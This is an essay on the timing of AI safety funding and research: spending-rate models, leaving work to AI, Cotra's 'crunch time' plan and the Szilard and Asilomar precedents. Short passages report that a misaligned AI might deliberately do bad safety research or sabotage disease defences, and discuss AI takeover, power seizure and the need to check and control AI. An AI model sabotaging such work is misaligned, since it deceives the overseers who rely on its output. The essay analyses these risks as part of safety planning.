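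The user also enters a probability for each arrival date. The best plan is the one with the highest average chance of success over all the dates, after a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes.

### How fast to spend

The recommended share of capital to spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030, was roughly as follows. (Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places for the hard case, hence the ranges.)

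| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year. Spending was split about evenly between research and influence.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to come soon and slower spending if it isn't. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder on the flat part of the curve does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, but only if there is time.

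The best plan typically raises the chance of success by only 5 to 15% compared with a default plan of spending what the investments earn. With the standard inputs, the best plan gives a chance of about 32%, so the gain is between 1.5 and 4 percentage points. The gain is small partly because the default plan already spends quickly. Cook and Corlouer assume that capital grows by 20% a year at first, falling towards 8.5%, so the default plan spends about 20% of capital in its first year. Compared with spending a constant 4%, the best plan is 12 to 39% better if the median date is 2030, and 2 to 12% better if it is 2050.

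Having more money matters at least as much as timing. In the same model, 10% more starting capital raises the chance of success by about 5%, and 50% more raises it by 22%. Good timing is therefore worth about as much as an extra tenth to a third of the budget. Cook and Corlouer based their estimate of the starting capital on a total of $32.3 billion, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried. His exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In the model, losing half the capital cuts the chance of success by 31%, about twice the usual maximum gain from good timing.

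The other inputs are also guesses. The model has around 40 of them, and Cook and Corlouer considered values of η from 0.1 to 0.6 plausible. When Cook let nearly all of the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, well below most of the rates in the table. That was a preliminary run with few samples, and it also allowed for spending after a late warning, which the model handles badly.

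### Serial research and late warnings

Cook and Corlouer also tried other values of α. A negative value makes each new piece of research more expensive than the last. They call such research highly serial, because progress depends on a few problems that few people can solve. A positive value means existing research opens up problems that people can work on in parallel. In both cases, the best plan is to spend faster than when α is zero. They found the serial result more surprising and left it for later work.

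This is weak evidence for starting long projects early. The equations don't require one stage to finish before another begins, so they don't represent serial depth in Ord's sense. The program also calculates the present stock of research from past spending, so changing α presumably changes how much research the field already has.

The model can include a late warning, or "fire alarm", after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The chance of success rose by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in the six months after the warning, and by 56% if it could spend 20% in the year after. Less intuitively, the prospect of a warning also meant that the funder should spend faster beforehand. Cook and Corlouer suggest that a warning works like extra money, which lets the funder reach the steep part of the curve.

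In comments on the model, Trammell pointed out an error in these results. The value of spending after the warning depends on the units used for money. Cook and Corlouer use an exponent of 0.3 for research spending before the warning and 0.05 after it, meaning to make late spending less productive. If a funder spends $1 billion a year, measured in millions, the formulas give 7.9 before the warning and 1.4 after it. Measured in tens of billions, the same spending gives 0.5 and 0.9, which makes late spending more productive. The main results assume no spending after a warning, so this error doesn't affect them. Cook accepted the criticism but later said he had not computed corrected results. Trammell thought that the model had the right general form for someone who controls the whole budget, but that its mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

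### A simpler model with much lower rates

A year earlier, Dickens (2021) had reached much lower figures in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* In this model, donors decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. Everyone dies if they haven't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors can spend any remaining money on other good things.

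With a median AGI date around 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a hundred years away, donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median ten years away, they should spend just 5% a year for the first decade, then 1 to 2% if AGI still hasn't arrived. Cook and Corlouer's figure for a median eight years away was 25 to 35% a year.

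Much of the gap comes from how the models value money left unspent when AGI arrives. In Cook and Corlouer's model, it is worth nothing. Dickens gives it value, so safety research has to be weighed against everything donors might buy later. In an earlier draft without this assumption, the recommended spending each decade was a much larger share of the money, and sometimes all of it.

Dickens also assumes that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately, so they lose little by spending it quickly. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent, $100 million a year for ten years buys five times as much research as $1 billion in a single year. A funder who expects returns to diminish that sharply has to start early. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate, though the years it takes to train researchers are evidence against Dickens's.

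In both models, an earlier date calls for faster spending, but that was plausible without a model. The two models' recommended rates, which a funder would most like to know, differ by a factor of five or more when the date is close.

### What carries over to people's time

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the problem of labour, because its funder's capacity includes people, skills and trust as well as money. The funder can either let this capacity grow or use some of it up on direct work. With a median arrival date of 2030, the best plan is to use 5 to 10% of capacity a year. With a median of 2040 or 2050, it is to use at most about 3% a year in the early years. Use is heaviest after the most likely arrival date, because capacity is still growing faster than the chance of arrival is falling.

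These percentages understate how many people should do direct work, because people, unlike money, are not used up by a year of direct work. The field loses only the growth they would have produced. Suppose that each person building capacity adds 0.4 of a person to the field each year, matching the 40% growth that Cook and Corlouer assume at first. Each person who does direct work for a year then leaves the field 0.4 of a person smaller than it would have been, so using up 5 to 10% of capacity corresponds to putting 12 to 25% of people on direct work. At the 20% growth they assume for later years, the share is 25 to 50%. For the later dates, it is at most 7 to 15%.

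That still leaves most people building capacity, but the result depends on how quickly direct work goes out of date. Cook and Corlouer assume that work such as applying safety ideas to current systems or asking policymakers for favours loses about 40% of its value each year. Research that stays useful for longer would justify more direct work early on.

Dickens applied a similar model to labour after a reader asked about it. If the field had 1% of the labour it needed, capacity building had a 20% annual return and the median date for AGI was 2050, the best plan was to do no direct work until 2050. That advice is hard to accept because there would be an even chance of AGI arriving before anyone had started direct work. Dickens wasn't sure the model handled labour correctly.

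Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, measured how much a team loses by planning for the wrong date. He considered the capacity model the better one for individuals and teams. In one example, a team that was nearly certain the median date was 2039 becomes convinced that it is 2027. Changing its plan improves its chance of success by about 45%. For a team that changes its mind in the opposite direction, the improvement is 18%. A change of less than ten percentage points in the team's confidence makes hardly any difference, so people needn't rearrange their work each time a forecast moves slightly.

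### One planner or many

Trammell's deeper objection was to the assumption of a single planner who controls the whole budget and can look for the best schedule. Someone who controls only part of the budget has to consider what others are doing and how they will respond. This makes the problem a game, which is much harder to solve with this many complications.

Suppose the best plan for a field is to spend $30 million now and $70 million later. If other donors will spend $20 million now, a donor with $1 million should give it all now. If they will spend $40 million now, she should save it. The best rate for the field is 30% in both cases, but hers is 100% in the first and zero in the second. If another donor gives a dollar less for every dollar she gives, the total doesn't change.

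Cook replied that a single planner was probably a good enough approximation for AI risk, because the funders share a goal and AI companies seem not to change their plans much in response. That may have been reasonable in 2022, when a few large funders dominated, but it is less reasonable now that many employees of AI companies have become rich. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025) discusses dipping into savings to give more right away, because Anthropic's staff might soon give billions of dollars, leaving good projects limited by capacity rather than money. Anthropic has since gone public (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026), so there may be little time left to give before its staff do.

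Large donors face the same question. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, favors 30 to 50%. It argues partly that investing in AI doesn't increase a donor's share of funding if other donors have made the same investment. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If she waits until her money has grown tenfold, everyone else's will have too, and her $10 billion may be 1% of a trillion dollars in annual funding.

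This argument assumes that a donor's impact depends on her share of total funding. If the later money could still buy ten times as much useful work, her smaller share would matter less. Manifund's other main argument is that new organisations need years to learn what works and earn trust, however much money they have. That argument doesn't depend on the donor's share. Forethought lists a similar worry among the objections to MacAskill's view, and adds that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

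### Newer models

Cook and Corlouer's three median dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away when they published. Ord's date of 2038 is now 12 years away, which would put the recommended rate between those in the first two columns of their table. But the field's money, research and influence have changed since 2022, so the table is a poor guide now. Cook hoped to publish an updated version, but nobody seems to have done so.

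Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, offers a much simpler rule. A donor who knew that AI would make her money useless in exactly t years would give away 1/t of it each year. Since she doesn't know the date, she averages over the possibilities:

share to give in year T = the sum, over every year t from T onwards, of (chance that AI arrives in year t) ÷ t

If AI is equally likely to arrive after five years or ten, the donor gives 15% of her starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. For a median arrival time of seven years, Dickens recommends giving about 20% at first and less each year after that. We can also apply the rule to Ord's forecast, which we simplify to a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives after three years and a 4 in 5 chance that it arrives after twenty. The donor would then give about 11% a year for three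 years and 4% a year after that.

The rule deals neatly with an uncertain date, but it may not give the best schedule. Dickens assumes an even spread is reasonable because early gifts have longer to compound and later ones are better informed, but doesn't try to weigh these advantages against each other. The rule also ignores investment returns and other donors, and can't be used to schedule labour.

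Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, schedules how an AI company divides its computing power between safety research, serving customers and making its models more capable. Like labour, computing power left unused today can't be saved for later. The model covers only the 18 months from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the risk at every later moment, so knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger.

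In Gan's main scenario, the best plan gives safety research its largest share of computing power, relative to customers, at the start. Taking computing power from customers in this way lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. (The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and isn't an estimate of the real risk.) Giving safety research a larger share later can be better only if its productivity grows by more than 5.5% a month, nearly doubling every year. Ord's guess about nearsightedness implies growth of only 7 to 10% a year. But the 5.5% threshold comes mostly from the assumption that safety research, unlike customers, doesn't benefit from growth in total computing power. If it does benefit, the threshold could be much lower.

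A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026), considers a more extreme plan in which the company does only safety research for up to a year, then resumes development. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can match the original pace of development with an eighth of its chips instead of half. Most of the rest can go to safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than in the main scenario. However, customers get nothing for the whole 30 months.

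Both papers model a single planner and represent the company's rivals only as a limit on how long it can delay. In their main scenarios, they also assume that what researchers learn from today's models works just as well on much stronger ones. If that knowledge loses value as AI improves, the case for learning first is weaker. Gan finds that waiting can then be better, especially if later research is also more productive, but waiting leaves people unprotected against whatever goes wrong in the meantime.

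## Should some of the work be left for AI systems to do?

The newest argument for delay is that AI systems may soon be able to do research themselves. Earlier tools only made human researchers more productive. If a company can run thousands of copies of a system that does a year of human research in a week, people add very little by doing the same research today.

One AI safety researcher worried that their own projects, which involved explaining what happens inside AI models and noticing when a model does something unusual, might be better left to later AI systems. Putting such work off makes sense only if later AI can do much of it and people can use that AI safely without already having the results. The second condition fails if people need to understand and monitor AI models before they can safely hand research over to them.

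Where both conditions hold, the researcher suggested doing other technical work now. Some of it would be on simpler methods for getting useful work safely out of the first AI systems that can do research. The rest would address questions that AI will be slow to help with, ideally ones whose answers let AI do the remaining work. For example, if people can define what makes an explanation of a model's behaviour good, AI could search for explanations that meet the definition.

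The researcher gave this argument only limited weight, though. Developing concepts is hard without running some experiments, so people may have to do some work now that AI could do later. The researcher also didn't trust forecasts of which work AI would automate first, which is a reason to keep the mix of research fairly close to what it would be otherwise. A reader added that people who have done a job by hand may be better at automating it.

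### What waiting saves

Suppose that a project would take a researcher three years by hand, and that tools arriving in a year will triple her speed. If she waits for the tools, she finishes in two years. If she starts now, she has two years' worth of work left when the tools arrive, does it in eight months and finishes 20 months from now. Waiting delays the result by four months, but she spends only 12 months on the project instead of 20.

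If the tools arrive after w years and make her s times as fast, starting now instead of waiting for them brings the result forward by w ÷ s years. This assumes that the project would take more than w years by hand and that the early work stays useful. The table uses the same three-year project and one-year wait.

| How many times as fast the tools make her | Finish if she starts now | Finish if she waits | Time gained by starting now |
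|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Year 2.1 | Year 2.7 | 7 months |
| 3 | Year 1.7 | Year 2.0 | 4 months |
| 10 | Year 1.2 | Year 1.3 | 5 weeks |
| 100 | Year 1.02 | Year 1.03 | 4 days |

If tools will later make someone a hundred times as fast, a year of work by hand now lets her finish only about four days sooner. That is too little to justify the year if she has anything else useful to do, but if she doesn't, she should still start now.

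Suppose she also has to persuade a government to adopt a safety rule, which takes a year and which the tools won't speed up. If she does the research first, she finishes it at year 1.7 and the persuading at year 2.7. If she starts with the government, she finishes that at year 1 and the research at year 2. Starting with the government therefore delays the research by four months but gets the rule adopted twenty months earlier. If the tools tripled her speed at both tasks, she would finish both by year 2 in either order. Leaving the research for later makes sense only if AI will speed it up more than whatever she would do instead.

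Waiting delays her more if the tools arrive late. If they are equally likely to arrive after one year or four, she finishes in 2.3 years on average by starting now and in 3.5 years by waiting.

The tools may also bring the danger closer. Suppose AI would become dangerous in three years at the present pace, but after one year the same tools triple the speed of AI development. The remaining two years of development then take eight months, and the danger arrives at about year 1.7. The researcher who started at once finishes just in time, while the one who waited is four months late. Faster tools are a reason to wait only if they speed up safety research more than they speed up AI development, or if people deliberately use more of them for safety.

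### Redirecting AI labour

Ajeya Cotra hopes people will deliberately leave some of the work to AI systems. She described her plan in an 80,000 Hours interview that Wiblin recorded in October 2025, when she was an adviser at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). She now works at METR. The plan is for a period she calls "crunch time", which begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of AI research. She thinks that, by default, it might then take only about a year to reach superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that nobody could control it. During that year, she wants society to move as much AI labour as possible from making AI more capable to protecting people from it. AI systems could look for ways to make their successors safe, patch software before attackers find the flaws, develop defences against new diseases, and help rival governments find agreements they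 can accept.

Cotra says that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some version of this. She is fairly optimistic about it, though she would much rather the transition took ten or twenty years than one.

The plan needs a window that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or a year. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything. The AI systems also have to be good at something besides improving AI. Cotra expects them to be less useful for tasks further from programming and machine learning. They could still help with the large part of safety research that resembles other machine learning research, but they might be much less help with moral philosophy, negotiation or policy.

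The systems might also have goals that conflict with people's. Cotra points out that such a system would have a reason to do bad safety research, and just as much reason to do bad work on defences against disease if it might one day want to use a disease to threaten people. People would have to check its work, and thorough checks could use up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Cotra guesses that if the plan fails, the most likely reason will be that companies redirect too little of their AI labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able researchers might put only 100 of them on safety, because its competitors are close behind. Wiblin notes that no company has said what fraction of its AI labour it would move. Cotra would like companies to raise the share steadily as AI improves, since large companies are bad at sudden changes.

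The value of human safety research today depends heavily on whether companies redirect AI labor to safety. Suppose people will have done 300 person-years of safety research before a one-year critical period. If the company in Cotra's example assigns 10,000 of its 100,000 AI researchers to safety, the total is 10,300 person-years. If it assigns 100, the total is 400. If these two cases are equally likely and returns are logarithmic, one more person-year of human work now is worth about 40% of what it would be worth if AI did no safety research. Nearly all of that value comes from the case where the company assigns only 100. The figure would fall to 10% only if the chance of the larger assignment were about 90%. So someone who puts off safety research because AI will do it is relying heavily on what companies will choose to do under pressure.

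Some work has to be done in sequence, which limits AI labour as well as human labour. Cotra says that solving a deep theoretical problem may take three or four insights, each hard to reach without the one before. Factories also take time to build, and American and Chinese officials would still have to meet and agree on a treaty even if AI had drafted it.

Cotra therefore wants people to start now on work with long lead times, such as stockpiling protective equipment and making the idea of the treaty familiar enough that politicians think of it when they need it. She also says people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all".

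Cotra's account gives funders some reason to save. More than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on human salaries, and she thought that in a few years most of it might be better spent on AI labour. But funders might not be able to buy that labour, because AI companies might keep their best systems to themselves or the price of computing power might soar. Cotra suggests holding shares in chipmakers as a partial hedge against that price rise. A foundation would also need to make decisions faster, because a process in which junior staff propose grants to their managers is badly suited to spending a billion dollars in a few months.

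### Which problems can wait for AI?

Some people take the argument further and conclude that alignment, or getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, is the only problem worth working on now. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence will take over, so no other problem will matter, while an aligned one can solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept this reasoning for some problems and reject it for many others.

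They would leave most of the search for new drugs to AI, if AI is about to make that search much faster. Someone who searches without it today helps patients only until the AI arrives and its discoveries far outnumber hers. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that lets people reshape their own or others' preferences, because both will probably come late in the period of rapid progress. They still want a few people to develop expertise in these technologies, in case they affect other problems.

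Other problems will arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of AI taking over by itself, since AI systems can take over more easily with the help of willing and powerful humans. The group would then control the more advanced AI that followed, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

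Sometimes people can delay the problem instead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time. People could then use advanced AI to think about how to share out space before anyone claims it.

Some opportunities to deal with a problem close before the problem arrives. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and those rules could affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Other work has to start early because it involves long delays. The people of the riverside town might sensibly leave the digging until a hired excavator comes next month, but they should ask the landowner for permission today. Negotiators may need years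 to agree a treaty, however good their AI advisers are. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so anyone who wants responsible people in charge when superintelligence arrives has to start well before then.

There are also agreements that people will accept only while they don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising to share the benefits if it is first to build superintelligence. Suppose the value a country gets from resources is the square root of its share of them. A guaranteed 20% share is then worth about 45% as much as total control, while a 20% chance of total control is worth only 20% as much. A country would accept the guarantee unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 45%, but once it had won, it would have no reason to sign.

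These are good reasons to start early, but they don't make early decisions wise. A bad rule that lasts 60 years does lasting harm, and people drafting rules today for property in space or the rights of AI systems know very little about either. The temporary ban on interstellar probes is attractive partly because it leaves the hard question for later. For the same reason, it may often be better to negotiate a limit on who can seize power than to settle in detail how they should use it.

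People can also make AI help arrive sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend collecting the data a useful system would need and writing clear questions for AI to work on. They also want governments to remove rules that keep civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models. The gain from such work can be large because many people share it. If someone spends a year on preparations that let 100 researchers triple their speed one month sooner, those researchers gain 200 months of work, or about 17 years.

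### Can unfinished research guide later AI?

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that safety research that would take people decades to finish may be worth doing even if AI will transform the world within a few years. People could tell AI systems to continue the unfinished work. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about which directions to pursue. Nesov thinks this applies especially to basic theory about how agents reason and decide, which has fewer short-term uses than work on current models.

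One reader replied that the research would be worth perhaps a tenth as much if time is short. A half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone to making existing systems safer or to policy. The paper might also point AI in the wrong direction. And researchers who already do long-term theory have an obvious motive to believe it will remain useful.

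The factor of ten is a guess, but suppose a programme is worth 100 units if people have time to finish it and 10 if AI has to take it over. Someone who sees a 20% chance that time is short should value it at 82 units, compared with 80 if unfinished work were worthless. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should value it at 19 units, compared with 10. Nesov's argument therefore makes little difference to people who expect to have decades, but it nearly doubles the programme's value for those who expect only a few years. Even then, they may be able to achieve more than 19 units with a quicker project.

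Another reader pointed out that somebody has to decide to put AI researchers on the programme. If the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, their AI systems will probably never work on it, so researchers should spend more effort on making their ideas credible. The same reader advised delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. (A working demonstration might be just what convinces the leaders, though, as the reader acknowledged.)

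Others doubted that company leaders would matter so much, because no company was far ahead of the rest, and as long as one sold access to a leading model, outsiders could use it to continue whatever research they liked. But the companies have far more computing power than outsiders, and they might keep more of it for themselves once AI could do their research. They might also stop selling their best models because of the risk of cyberattacks. If progress sped up enough, a model 90 days behind the best could be drastically less capable. An outside researcher who plans to hand her work to AI should therefore try to arrange access in advance.

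The note *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* gives a more general way to think about what early work contributes. In the additive view, people do some of the research and AI does the rest, and only the total matters. In the multiplicative view, people direct AI researchers as a professor directs students, so the value of the AI's work depends on how well the people directing it understand the subject.

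The earlier figures were 300 person-years of human research and 10,000 of AI research. If the two simply add up, one more year of human research adds one year to the total. But if the value of the AI research is proportional to people's understanding, and their understanding is proportional to the research they have done, the extra year makes the AI research 1/300 more valuable, which is equivalent to adding about 33 years of AI research.

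How much a person needs to understand to direct AI probably depends on the task. They can manage with little understanding if a computer can check the answer, as it can for a formal proof, but understanding matters much more when nobody can easily check it. One reader of the note found AI useful only on questions whose answers they almost knew already, because they could then recognise wrong answers.

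Another participant in the discussion doubted that human supervisors would hold AI research back for long, and expected fear of using the most capable systems to be a more lasting obstacle. On this view, someone who wants AI to solve a particular problem should work on ways to check and control AI instead of studying the problem, and everyone else's research would benefit too. The objection was that nobody can measure the risk of using a system, so nobody can say that a new method of checking makes a stronger system as safe as a weaker one. The participant answered that it would be enough for a company's safety team to be equally worried about the two systems.

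The participant also recommended early work on problems that AI will be slow to help with, including policy, and on problems that a few years of human effort might turn into ones AI can solve. A researcher who chooses the second kind should be able to say what she will hand over at the end, such as a definition or a test that AI can use to check whether it has succeeded.

### What AI researchers could do in late 2026

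People waiting for AI to do research can already get some help from it, but it is hard to say how much. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central figure of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the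 conclusion. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI had automated parts of the work, but people were still involved. But at the end of November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the Gemini 4 models. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he didn't claim the process runs without people. The company may have changed its assessment as it released more models, or AI may have greatly sped up parts of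 the work without having much effect on the whole.

AI can greatly speed up parts of a project without speeding up the whole by much. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. In a discussion of Kwa's essay on Anthropic's productivity, a reader pointed out that if everything besides coding used to take half the time and is still necessary, no improvement in coding can more than double the output.

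The newest evidence comes close to measuring what a researcher gains by waiting for a better model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. On the three-year project, waiting a year for a gain of that size would delay the result by about seven months. But the task was short and had an obvious measure of success, while many questions in safety research take longer and have no such measure.

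Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, which is less tidy. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later test of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

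Cotra expects AI to be best at tasks where success shows quickly, because companies can train it on those most easily. It may take a year to learn whether a research plan was good, far longer than it takes to see whether a program runs. If she is right, a safety researcher has a better case for putting off a large programming job than for putting off the decision about what the program should test. That could change quickly, and none of these studies measured safety research. Cotra did say that her friends who were getting large speed-ups from AI were safety researchers, but that was an impression from a year before Epoch's tests.

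## What does the record of early work show?

Most of the numbers in the debate about timing are guesses, but some of the considerations can be checked against past attempts to head off dangerous technologies. In 2015 Katja Grace studied two of these attempts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had the largest technical AI safety group at the time. One was the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep nuclear research secret. The other was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. People often cite both as proof that scientists can see a danger coming and reduce it.

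Grace wanted to know whether AI safety work was unrealistically ambitious. This work tries to prevent a new kind of danger, based on complicated predictions that few eminent scientists then worried about. Its remedies may have few other uses. Its researchers get little feedback and start at least fifteen years before they expect the danger. If past efforts had succeeded under the same conditions, there would be less reason for pessimism.

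### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936. Grace found it unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the technology or to interest the military, but it did neither, according to MIRI's summary in *New report* (2015).

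Szilard also tried to organise other physicists. In 1935 he proposed that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He predicted that many people would think it premature to act until it was too late. Leading British physicists did think it premature, with good reason, because none of the reactions he was considering would have worked. He was still testing one element after another, and hadn't reached uranium, when other scientists discovered at the end of 1938 that its atoms could split.

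So Szilard was right about the danger but couldn't yet do much about it. He also lost his head start quickly once the news about uranium was out. In the previous six years, only he and one Soviet physicist had thought of a neutron chain reaction. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that three more physicists then thought of it within about a week of one another. Szilard had meant to ask two of them for secrecy immediately, but a bad cold delayed him.

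Szilard's next attempt nearly worked. In early 1939 he and a few friends persuaded the main American groups to hold back their papers, and two prominent British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Szilard had written to Joliot in February to say that a cable might follow, and when none came for weeks, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. They had also read a mistaken press report suggesting that an American group had already announced the key result. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Official research programmes soon began in Britain and Germany.

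Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr or a leading American had proposed it, instead of two refugees with little standing at Columbia University. Szilard had spent five years on the physics, but in 1939 he needed influence with a laboratory in Paris. This supports Ord's view that general-purpose resources are worth acquiring early.

Szilard got further in 1940. He persuaded Louis Turner to withhold a paper on what was later called plutonium, and he pressed to keep secret Fermi's measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Gregory Breit, who had learned of the problem in long conversations with Szilard and a colleague, used a new committee post to set up a voluntary censorship system. Within weeks it covered all American research on splitting uranium. Breit had a position Szilard lacked, so the time Szilard spent convincing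 him may have been more useful than the patent.

The effect of the secrecy is less clear. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor, so they relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Publishing Fermi's figure could have corrected them. But Soviet physicists published an accurate result about graphite, a form of carbon, in an American journal in 1940, and Ord notes that the Germans seem not to have noticed it, though they might have paid more attention to Fermi. The Germans also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb for themselves in July 1940, about two months after the Americans. And when well-known physicists stopped publishing, Soviet scientists guessed that the United States was building a bomb.

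Grace concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may not have mattered much, since it fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This judgement has better support than most claims about what might have happened, because five countries tried to build a bomb in the same years and historians can compare their efforts.

Szilard's warning to his own side also took a long time to have much effect. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee that achieved little. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb over the next three years and more than a hundred times as much in the three years after. Grace found no sign that the committee had caused the acceleration. Ord gives much of the credit to Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme who flew to America and found that the committee's head had filed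 away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists.

AI Impacts considers Szilard's patent a reasonably good example of early action, though nobody knows how soon he expected the bomb. Its list of examples has four entries, all about nuclear weapons. Three are things Szilard did, and the fourth is a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs burn indefinitely and leave battlefields uninhabitable. Wells may not have been trying to reduce the risk. We can't learn how often early action works from four examples involving one technology, even if each had succeeded.

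### Asilomar and an immediate danger

The biologists at Asilomar were dealing with experiments they could already do. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but stopped when another scientist, Bob Pollack, objected. The following year a new method made such experiments far easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to suspend some of them, and everyone complied. The Asilomar conference ended the pause in February 1975 and recommended safety rules. The main American funder of the research made these rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

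The whole process, from the new method to the rules, took less than two years. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found almost no sign that anyone was preparing for dangers fifteen years away. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that the participants spent little time on anything more than five years away. Grace also found no earlier research on the problem that had helped the participants, and Baltimore knew of nobody who had predicted the new method.

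This fits Hanson's advice to wait until a problem is concrete, but it's weak evidence that waiting is safe, since the danger turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether people in 1975 should have known that. Nobody can say how well the rules would have worked against a real threat, and the weakened bacteria that scientists developed as a safeguard survived better outside the laboratory than expected.

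Grace also explains why moderate precautions may do little against an extreme danger. Suppose an organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and new procedures halve the chance. The procedures prevent half the harm if the organism gives people a stomach ache, but if it would destroy civilisation, they only delay the catastrophe by about a month.

The lasting benefit was better laboratory practice. Many of the scientists entering the field had no training in handling microbes, and the rules required them to learn. The conference also benefited from earlier work not aimed at this problem. Biologists had met eighteen months before to discuss the risks of tumour viruses, and several of the organisers knew the ethical debate about genetic engineering. One of them, Maxine Singer, had introduced Berg to the bioethicist Leon Kass over dinner in 1970. The groundwork that helped was mostly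 general, as Ord's advice would suggest, although Grace couldn't tell how much difference it made.

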